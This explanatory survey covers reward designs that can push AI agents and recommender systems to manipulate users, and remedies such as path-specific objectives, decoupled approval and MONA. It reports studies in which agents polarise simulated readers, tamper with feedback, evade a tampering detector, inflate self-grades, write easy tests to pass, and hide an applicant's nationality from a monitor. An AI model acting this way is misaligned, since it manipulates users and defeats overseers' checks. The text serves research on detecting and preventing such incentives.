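An agent rewarded for informative replies might learn to ask generic questions like "Tell me more about yourself." To check for this, Kong and colleagues separated generic open questions from targeted ones, which asked about a detail the task was known to need. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted and 12.4% were generic. Response length correlated weakly with the reward, at 0.157.

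The two percentages would be less impressive if targeted questions were much more common to begin with. A comparison between responses of similar length also favoured targeted questions, which is better evidence that the reward doesn't just favour longer responses. When the researchers removed the varying weight, generic questions became much more frequent, and the conversations and responses grew longer. The reward therefore did create an incentive to ask generic questions and draw out more talk, and the varying weight helped to limit it.

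On the customer-service benchmark, the researchers also checked whether the reward tracked useful actions by labelling the agent's actions as good, meaningless or informative failures. The log-probability of the next action shifted by an average of 0.380 after a good action and 0.017 after a meaningless one.

These tests check for padding, not for whether the agent steers the user's answers. "You'd prefer the cheap flight, wouldn't you?" would probably count as targeted, because it asks about the budget, which the agent needs to know for the task. If the user gives in, the reply changes the agent's next action and earns the same information reward as an honest answer would. In most of these tasks, the agent would gain nothing in the end from steering the user, because hidden program tests or fixed travel requirements determine whether it succeeds. One of the training environments does reward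 the agent for persuading a simulated user to adopt a given opinion, but persuasion is the assigned task in that environment.

GPT-4o-mini played all the users in training. Scores stayed about the same or rose when the stronger GPT-4.1 replaced it at test time, so the agents hadn't merely learned the quirks of one simulator. But both simulators are language models following scripts, some of which include instructions to resist persuasion.

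### Becoming confidently wrong from documents

An agent can earn an entropy reward for a false belief even when it has nobody to persuade. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents that search for documents to answer factual questions.

The method estimates the agent's belief by having it answer the question several times, both with and without the retrieved documents. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as the same answer. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives a distribution over possible answers, and documents that concentrate this distribution reduce its entropy.

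Hu and colleagues point out that an agent's probability distribution over answers may concentrate on the wrong one. Suppose the agent gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer 40%, then finds a misleading page and becomes 95% sure of the wrong answer. Its entropy has fallen by 0.68 bits, so a reward for reducing entropy would encourage it to find more pages like that. They therefore reward the agent for increasing the log-probability of the known correct answer, which in this case falls by 3.58 bits. They combine this with a reward for getting the final answer right, and report average improvements of up to 5.4% over strong earlier methods.

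This is the same fix as using log-accuracy gain for the teacher, and Deng and colleagues used it for their clarifying questions. It is easier to apply here because the agent's searches can't change the answer to a factual question, and the trainers can look that answer up. The case also shows that part of what went wrong in the teaching experiment can be explained without manipulation. An entropy reward will reinforce confident errors wherever the estimator can be misled, whether by a bad web page or by a teacher who keeps talking about hands-on activities.

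### Questions put to real people

Evidence about people is more limited and comes from records of ordinary chatbot use. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. The assistants were chatbots in three of the collections and human volunteers in the fourth.

A question counted as curious if it invited the user to explain, examine an assumption or consider an alternative. "What assumptions are you making?" qualified, but "Would you like me to continue?" didn't. Curious questions made up only 17% to 28% of the total.

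Borah and colleagues then paired each curious question with an ordinary one from the same family of models on the same broad topic, matching conversations that had gone similarly up to that point. In the three chatbot collections, users showed curiosity in their next message 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more often after a curious question, and their messages tended to be longer. In the collection with human-written assistants, the difference was only 1.5 points and could easily have been chance. Borah and colleagues call these results associations. A user who is already curious may prompt such questions, and matching can't fully rule that out.

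If the effect is real, it is mostly good news. In a separate study, people found curious questions useful, especially for advice, creative work and research. The effect would also mean that an assistant's questions change how people later behave, which Wan and colleagues' model omits because it assumes a fixed user.

Borah and colleagues also have a separate category for leading or steering questions, such as "Isn't this clearly best?" A check for manipulation would need this category most. A language model sorted the questions, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time on whether a question was curious. They disagreed mainly on sensitive, leading or confusing questions, which the model tended to mark as problematic or unclear, while the annotators marked them simply as curious or not.

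## Recommender systems and the predictability of users

A recommender system chooses the posts, videos or songs that millions of people see every day. Its designers usually reward it for engagement, such as clicks, rather than for learning about those people, but it learns what each person likes because that helps it get clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the same reward gives it a reason to make people easier to learn about.

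Russell claims in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms maximising clicks over the long term will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He writes more cautiously that this effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

Suppose a news app shows one story a day to a reader who wants politics or sports at random, with equal probability. The app gets a click about half the time. If months of political stories make the reader want politics nine days in ten, the app can get a click on those days by always showing politics. Uncertainty about what the reader wants each day has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The app isn't rewarded directly for that reduction, but it couldn't get the extra clicks without it.

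Predictability helps the app only as a means of getting clicks, so the incentive differs from the one a certainty reward creates. A reader who stops clicking on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the app no clicks. The app also has a harmless alternative, which is to tell the two kinds of day apart, perhaps by asking the reader. If it could do this, it would get a click every day, and giving the reader a taste for politics would add nothing. The incentive to change people is therefore strongest where their choices are hard to predict but easy to influence.

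Clicks are a dated example. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that click-through rates rewarded misleading thumbnails, and that platforms moved to signals such as watch time, completion, shares and comments. Russell's argument still applies, because an app designed to maximize watch time also has to predict what people will watch.

### Predictable, easy to satisfy, extreme

People often confuse Russell's claim that recommenders make users more predictable with the claims that they make users easier to satisfy or more extreme. Users become more predictable when an observer can guess their choices more accurately, easier to satisfy when the available content gets more engagement from them, and more extreme when their views move away from the middle.

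These changes can come apart. Take a reader who clicks on 30% of centrist political stories, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each click:

| What the reader comes to click on | Clicks per story | Uncertainty (bits) | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of centrist stories | 0.1 | 0.47 | More predictable, harder to satisfy |
| 50% of centrist stories | 0.5 | 1 | Less predictable, easier to satisfy |
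| 90% of centrist stories | 0.9 | 0.47 | More predictable, easier to satisfy |
| 30% of fringe stories instead | 0.3 | 0.88 | More extreme only |

An app rewarded for clicks gains in both of the middle rows, but the reader becomes more predictable in only one of them. Predictability and clicks rose together in the politics-and-sport example because the only obstacle to getting clicks was uncertainty about which story to show.

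Russell's link between predictability and extremism depends on a further premise, stated in *Human Compatible* (2019), that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. That may be true on some platforms and false on others. Someone whose only interest is cricket is also very predictable. Russell's chapter treats making people easier to satisfy as a separate open problem, and it applies even to assistants that are not designed to maximize clicks.

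### The path through the user's opinions

Carey and colleagues drew a causal diagram of Russell's example. The algorithm decides which posts to show, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the influenced opinions affect the clicks that earn reward:

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

Under the path test described earlier, the algorithm may have a control incentive over the user's opinions. For instance, Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

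In a made-up example, a user clicks on 40% of local news stories and 30% of angry political ones, but each angry story raises the chance of a click on the next by 5 percentage points, up to 80%. Over 100 posts, local news gets 40 clicks on average and angry politics gets about 77. Over the first five posts, the two get the same number on average. An algorithm that maximizes clicks therefore has an incentive to show angry politics only if it looks at least six posts ahead.

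Carey and colleagues doubt that the first arrow can be removed, because any content can influence opinion. They propose to cut the second by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the example, an angry story would then earn 0.3 every time, however angry the user had become, and the algorithm would keep recommending local news. This is a simple case of an objective that ignores a chosen causal path.

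The remedy fails if the prediction model is fitted to users who have already been influenced. A model fitted to users who had seen dozens of angry stories would predict 80%, and the incentive would return. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or one learned by showing each user a single post. They also warn about proxies. For example, an algorithm with no incentive to influence opinions but a strong incentive to influence mood might choose the same angry stories.

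A fixed record of a user's preferences also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system that scored its recommendations by the user's old preferences would keep showing them little political content. To fix this, the designer has to separate changes in preferences that the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

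### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Recommenders scored on prediction accuracy rather than clicks can have the same incentive. Researchers call a forecast performative when issuing it changes the outcome. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, so a model can lower its error only by predicting better. When its forecasts affect people, the model can also lower its error by making them easier to predict.

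Suppose an app shows more politics the more confident its model is that a reader will click on it, and the reader's taste follows. If the model forecasts a chance q of a click, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. The model's error is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0:

| Forecast | True chance of a click | Average error |
|---|---|---|
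| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the middle forecast is right about the reader, but it has the largest error of the three because a reader who clicks half the time is as hard to predict as a coin flip. Either extreme forecast makes the reader's clicks less random, and the error is the same whether the reader ends up keen on politics or bored by it.

Whether a model ends up making extreme forecasts depends on how its designers train it. If they keep refitting it to readers' latest behaviour, a forecast of 100% becomes 80%, then 68%, and settles at 50%. If they deploy several models and keep the one with the lowest error, they will select one with extreme forecasts.

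Performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict, can be useful. For example, a collision alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An alarm scored only on accuracy would score higher if drivers ignored it.

### When training reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike study the choice between those two ways of lowering error. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. A recommender trained only on the next click may have an incentive to change its users but never learn to act on it, since the benefit comes later. A change in the training method can reveal this hidden incentive.

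The change they studied was population-based training. Several copies of a learner train side by side, and at intervals the method replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. Because this outer loop selects learners by their scores, it can favour a learner whose earlier actions made its later task easier.

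In one of their two small tests, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but reduces the later error by more than that if the other number varies enough.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so constant defection averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. The designers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it passes if it defects. Cooperation represents changing users, because both give up reward now to improve the situation later.

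Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training but often failed under population-based training, especially when the population was large and selection frequent. Some failed even when selection used scores from a single round, and Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism to explain this. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current score is high and selection rewards its current cooperation. The same correlation affected Q-learning with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time although its discount factor was zero. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee that a learner will ignore the future.

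Their proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that make such improvements. Context swapping returned the results of both tests to near-normal levels, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and selection at every step.

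Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Putting an article at the top for one type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic. Users visited more often if they liked what they saw and less often if they didn't. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. At the same level of accuracy, it produced more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well here.

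The researchers built the users to change, so the experiment can't show that real users do. It shows that two recommenders with the same measure of success can change users by different amounts because they were trained differently. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Russell's wording doesn't cover this form of predictability, in which an audience becomes easier to predict because the unpredictable people leave, even if nobody who stays has changed.

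### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a recommender a longer horizon and a direct way to change users' tastes. It made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time the recommender showed left-wing users a right-wing article, they became more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a cap of 75%. Right-wing users responded to left-wing articles in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people.

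The recommender's only input was its past recommendations and the clicks they got. It was trained by Q-learning on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right, and learned a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user by then liked much more. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't shift, but it did use it on users who weren't in its training set.

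Wasting a quarter of the session can still increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate earn the recommender 12 clicks. Even if it needed 16 right-wing articles to push the user to the cap, it would get 1.6 clicks from those and 10.5 from the remaining 14, for a total of 12.1.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten turns and then keeps to whichever source has done best. They conclude that the learned strategy was unsafe and unnecessary, because the simple rule was safer and earned about as much reward. This is a little generous to the simple rule. About a third of its random recommendations come from the opposing side, so it polarises users by accident, and some of its reward may come from that polarisation.

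By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned a different policy had recommendations not affected users' tastes. Researchers can apply this definition in a simulation by switching the effect off and training again, but nobody can switch it off on a real platform.

The study also explains why remedies for agents that steer their own reward functions don't transfer easily to recommenders. The recommender's reward function is fixed, with a click always worth 1. The user is part of the environment, so changing the user changes how the environment responds to the recommender but not the recommender's goal. In the simulation, users became both easier to satisfy and more partisan because the rule linked the two. Their clicks became only slightly more predictable, since a click with a 75% chance has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.97 for one with a 40% chance.

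### A penalty for leaving safe ground

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) deliberately built predictability into their simulation. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle, and an item appeals more to a user the closer it is to the user's taste. Users choose by a version of the Boltzmann rule in which their reliability, β, depends on their taste. β peaks at 1 for tastes near 80 degrees and at 4 for tastes near 270 degrees.

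Suppose a user chooses between one item worth 1 to them and one worth −1. With β at 1, they choose the better item 88% of the time and get an average value of 0.76. With β at 4, they almost always choose the better item and get an average of 0.999. The more predictable user gets more value from the same content, so a recommender rewarded for engagement gains by moving users towards 270 degrees.

The simulated users started with tastes near 130 degrees and gradually adopted tastes they expected their feed to satisfy. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over the whole interaction moved their tastes far from the starting point and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender, which considered only the next choice, moved them in the same direction but less strongly. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards the other attractive region.

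The researchers then added a penalty for leaving what they call "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They used two reference points: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. The penalised recommender earned reward for choices that suited the user's current tastes and both reference tastes, with equal weight. The average totals were:

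| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by showing users things their earlier selves would slightly have disliked. The penalised one had the highest sum, as expected, because its designers trained it to maximise that sum. However, its engagement was 5.28 rather than 7.49, a drop of about 30% that puts it below the plain myopic recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this sacrifice slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

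Those figures assume that the designer knows exactly how tastes respond to a feed. The researchers also tried learning this from the histories of 7,500 simulated users, each with ten choices. A penalised recommender trained on the learned model still scored 15.52 when they tested it on the actual simulated users, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the harmful, unpenalised recommender was 7.17, about twice the actual score.

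The penalty is also cautious by design. A listener who discovers opera through a recommendation has moved away from both reference points, and the penalty treats that like any other departure. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive.

### What happens on real platforms

A direct test of Russell's claim would randomly assign people to a recommender that plans ahead or to one that doesn't, then measure whether the first group's choices become easier to predict. Outsiders can rarely run this test, and the closest studies each omit part of it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that researchers need the platform's permission to monitor a deployed system, and that companies seldom grant it when the results might embarrass them.

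The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable.

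Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views, according to Nature Asia. PsyPost (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that users had followed conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept seeing their posts after it was switched off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects.

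So a real feed algorithm can change what people think. The experiment didn't measure whether users became more predictable, and it doesn't show that the algorithm changed their opinions because doing so increased engagement. It also counts somewhat against the link to extremism. According to a published summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, two signs of polarisation, users' party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side, did not change.

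On a much larger scale, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reported an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations moved viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, and made users rely more on recommendations. Individual users' viewing could still have narrowed, because the spread of viewing across titles doesn't measure how predictable each viewer is. For example, if ten people who all alternate between the same two shows each settle on a different show, viewing spreads from two titles to ten while every viewer becomes completely predictable.

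*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model to estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one would cut engagement by 4%, or by 12% if the replacement used popularity alone, and would also reduce the variety of what people watch. Most of the recommender's benefit comes from matching people with the right titles, and little from just showing them titles. This favours the explanation that the recommender succeeds by predicting what people like rather than by changing it, but can't rule out that years of recommendations helped to form the tastes that the system now matches.

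On TikTok, people's viewing looks narrow by the day and varied by the month. *Counting How the Seconds Count*, a 2025 analysis of users' watch histories, found that *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025)

The median user spent only 21% of six months' viewing on their five favourite kinds of video, and those favourites changed over time. A recommender that had made its users steadily more predictable should have produced more concentrated and stable viewing, but without a comparison group the histories can't show what the algorithm caused.

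*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by contrast, found that each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender and dataset it tested. It models the loop in which users respond to recommendations and the algorithm retrains on their responses. If real users behave like the modeled ones, some narrowing would come from the loop itself, and narrowing alone wouldn't show that an algorithm had learned to cause it.

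*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) provides the measurement that a direct test needs. It uses entropy to estimate how predictable each user's next choice is, and compares groups of users, such as those who choose more or fewer obscure items, but not the same kind of user under different algorithms. Applying its measure in a randomised experiment like the one on X would come much closer to settling Russell's claim.

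### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chatbots allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can tell a chatbot exactly which opinion to push. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

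| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on the attitude scale was just large enough to distinguish from chance. The 1-point shift could have been due to chance, since its uncertainty interval (−1.6 to 3.7 points) includes zero.

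Part of the problem was that people rarely heard the arguments. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters. The arguments also had little effect on people who did hear them. Velez and colleagues estimate that passing remarks in chats about other topics shifted the people who heard them because of the experiment by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the sustained argument in the open conversation.

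An additional test supports this. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The covert assistant was instructed to persuade, and no reward shaped its behaviour, so the experiment measures how far such influence can go, but not whether training would produce it. The assistant also had a harder task than Russell's recommender, because it had to argue against what people already thought. A system that gains from predictability can push people in whichever direction is easiest, including further towards views they already lean towards. A recommender also chooses every item in the feed, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence the user.

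People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study. A system rewarded for long-term engagement would lose reward by driving such users away, which discourages clumsy influence more than subtle influence. When Velez and colleagues replayed users' messages and scored the replies with a model of what people like, the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones.

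## Designs that reward learning without rewarding control

The music assistant can become certain by changing its user's taste, by pressing for clearer answers or by misleading the estimator that reads them. Most remedies address only one of these kinds of manipulation, so a designer has to know which one a given remedy stops.

### Scoring the target as it was

One repair is to score the assistant on what it knows about the user's taste as it stood before the assistant did anything. By then that taste is a fact about the past, and no campaign can change it. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024) develops a score of this kind for sensing problems. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities, and adjusts the agent's policy by gradient descent to minimise

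H(initial state | everything observed)

The entropy of the initial state is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can lower this quantity only by gaining information.

In the A/B example, this score favoured asking over converting. But it still rewards interrogation, and once the assistant has its answer, the score no longer gives it any reason to leave the user's taste alone.

The estimator must also account for how much the assistant's behaviour has affected the answers. If it assumes that tastes never change, it will treat a converted user's answer of "A" as evidence that the user always liked A, and the assistant will again be rewarded for converting users.

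A score tied to last year's taste also becomes less useful as people change. The designer could reset the target every month, so that in February the assistant has to learn what the user liked on 1 February. But the assistant can influence that taste in January. If it is already fairly sure what the user likes, it can score higher in February by unsettling the user's taste just before the reset, which gives it more to learn.

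### Ignoring gains through a protected variable

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the original reward but change which effects of an action count towards it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to say which beliefs the agent should encourage, so the designer removes any incentive to influence them.

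The calculation starts with a default action. The designer estimates how the delicate variable would develop after that default, then scores each possible action a by

the expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate variable develops as it would have after the default

Everything else responds to the action as usual. The designer can estimate the default course by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how the variable normally develops, or freezing the variable at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive to manipulate returns. The counterfactual construction for learned reward functions is a special case of this design.

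In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent barges and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores barging as though the person were still blocking the path, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

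If the designer of the music assistant protects the user's taste in this way, the assistant gets no reward for a campaign to change it. The score still rewards honest questions, but it also rewards interrogation, because interrogation works through the user's answers. The designer can't just protect the answers as well, because the assistant learns by affecting what the user says, and a score that ignored this effect would give it no credit for asking.

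An agent that ignores a variable also has no reason to look after it. Carey and Everitt point out that a similar objective for shutdown instructions removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but doesn't encourage the agent to make sure the human is properly informed before giving one.

### The causal model behind the calculation

The designer has to draw the causal graph correctly, which is hard when the variables are psychological. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. They distinguish removing an incentive, for example by restricting what the system can do to people, from hiding it by optimising with a causal model that leaves the influence out. A path-specific objective hides the incentive, because manipulation would still raise the original reward. The agent ignores that gain only as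 long as the calculation accounts for every route by which manipulation could happen.

Even with the right graph, no experiment can measure the score when effects unfold over several steps. The designer would need to observe a user whose answers reflect a conversation but whose taste is what it would have been without that conversation. In a simulator, the designer can run both versions, with and without the conversation, using the same random numbers, but for real people the designer has to rely on further assumptions.

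Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in the topics they see. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

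Interests still drifted under every method, and even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not it has an incentive to do so. The method therefore makes people safe only if their tastes are what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. If the content that most interests a user also radicalises them, the agent will radicalise them even without an incentive to do so.

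### Judging an action the agent did not take

An agent that learns from people's ratings can have an incentive to corrupt those ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings, or whose preferences follow simple rules.

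In their design, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose an assistant can ask a plain question, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever rating the user gives next. If the user rates the action just taken, the question gets 1 and the flattery gets 5. If the user instead rates an independently drawn action, and the assistant chooses each action half the time, flattery adds 2.5 on average to both ratings. The question then gets 3.5 and the flattery 2.5, so training favours the question by the correct margin of 1.

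The proof for policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, has the same structure. The average update is

E[(approval + inflation) × ∇ log π(query)]

where ∇ log π(query) is the direction that makes the queried action more likely. The inflation depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query, so its contribution is E[inflation] × E[∇ log π(query)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

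This requires accurate approval and corruption that adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues regard the second assumption as too strong for many real settings. They call an action self-aggrandising if it raises its own ratings in particular, such as playing jazz until the user approves of jazz. If flattery adds 5 only to ratings of flattery, and the assistant flatters with probability p, then flattery gets an average rating of 5p, compared with 1 for the question. Training discourages flattery while p is below 20% and encourages it above that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that guarantees could still hold while such actions stay rare, but they did not prove it.

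### Tests of decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the design in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
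|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The bottom row shows how often an agent with nothing to gain disturbs the blocks by accident, and the best decoupled agent matched that rate. Much of the improvement over ordinary training came before decoupling was added, from rating each action for its long-term value and optimising one step at a time. Agents trained this way without decoupling tampered with blocks they came across on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them.

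The tampering detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A designer who penalises detected manipulation of users should expect a similar result.

These experiments used an ideal supervisor, a network that had learned the value of every action from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent didn't take, without seeing their results. For the music assistant, the supervisor would have to rate how useful a question would have been without hearing the answer.

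In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) ran a simpler test on two small language models. Each model did a task and then graded its own work from 0 to 1. This grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an external score. On summarisation, grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama-3.1-8B mostly abandoned the task when its own grade was the reward, and its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with 0.20 when the external score was the reward. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic.

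The external score measured overlap with a reference summary, and a decent summary can overlap very little, so part of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. The difference between the conditions is better evidence, since both used the same grading prompt. A certainty reward based on an agent's own reported confidence would have the same weakness as self-grading, because the agent could report that it was sure. Africa and Ting warn that cutting the link between self-grades and reward may not be enough, because models that understand their situation could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

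### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made one-step optimisation the centre of a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later

and nothing that happens afterwards feeds back into the training of that step. The agent can still follow long plans, but only ones that the overseer can see the point of in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that such an agent has a control incentive over the immediate result of its action and over its current reward, but not over any later state or reward.

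In the earlier example, angry political stories start with fewer clicks than local news but gain more over time. A recommender trained this way would keep showing local news unless the overseer approved of angry stories for their later effect.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, then bad code that passed them. This resembles an agent making its source predictable, since the model shapes the evidence first and benefits from it later. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests.

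In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

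The third was a grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score by pushing in two. MONA prevented this.

### What one-step training leaves and costs

MONA doesn't stop manipulation that pays off within a single step. An agent can flatter someone, or ask a leading question and get an obliging answer, within one turn of a conversation. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action. A designer can shorten the steps so that people can judge each one, but then needs more judgements.

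The approval also has to come from a prediction, not from what the agent's action led to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed this by scoring each loan summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summaries for the frozen copy to find. Designers usually calculate rewards for learning from the answer that came back. To follow MONA strictly, the overseer would instead have to rate a question by how informative it looked before anyone answered it.

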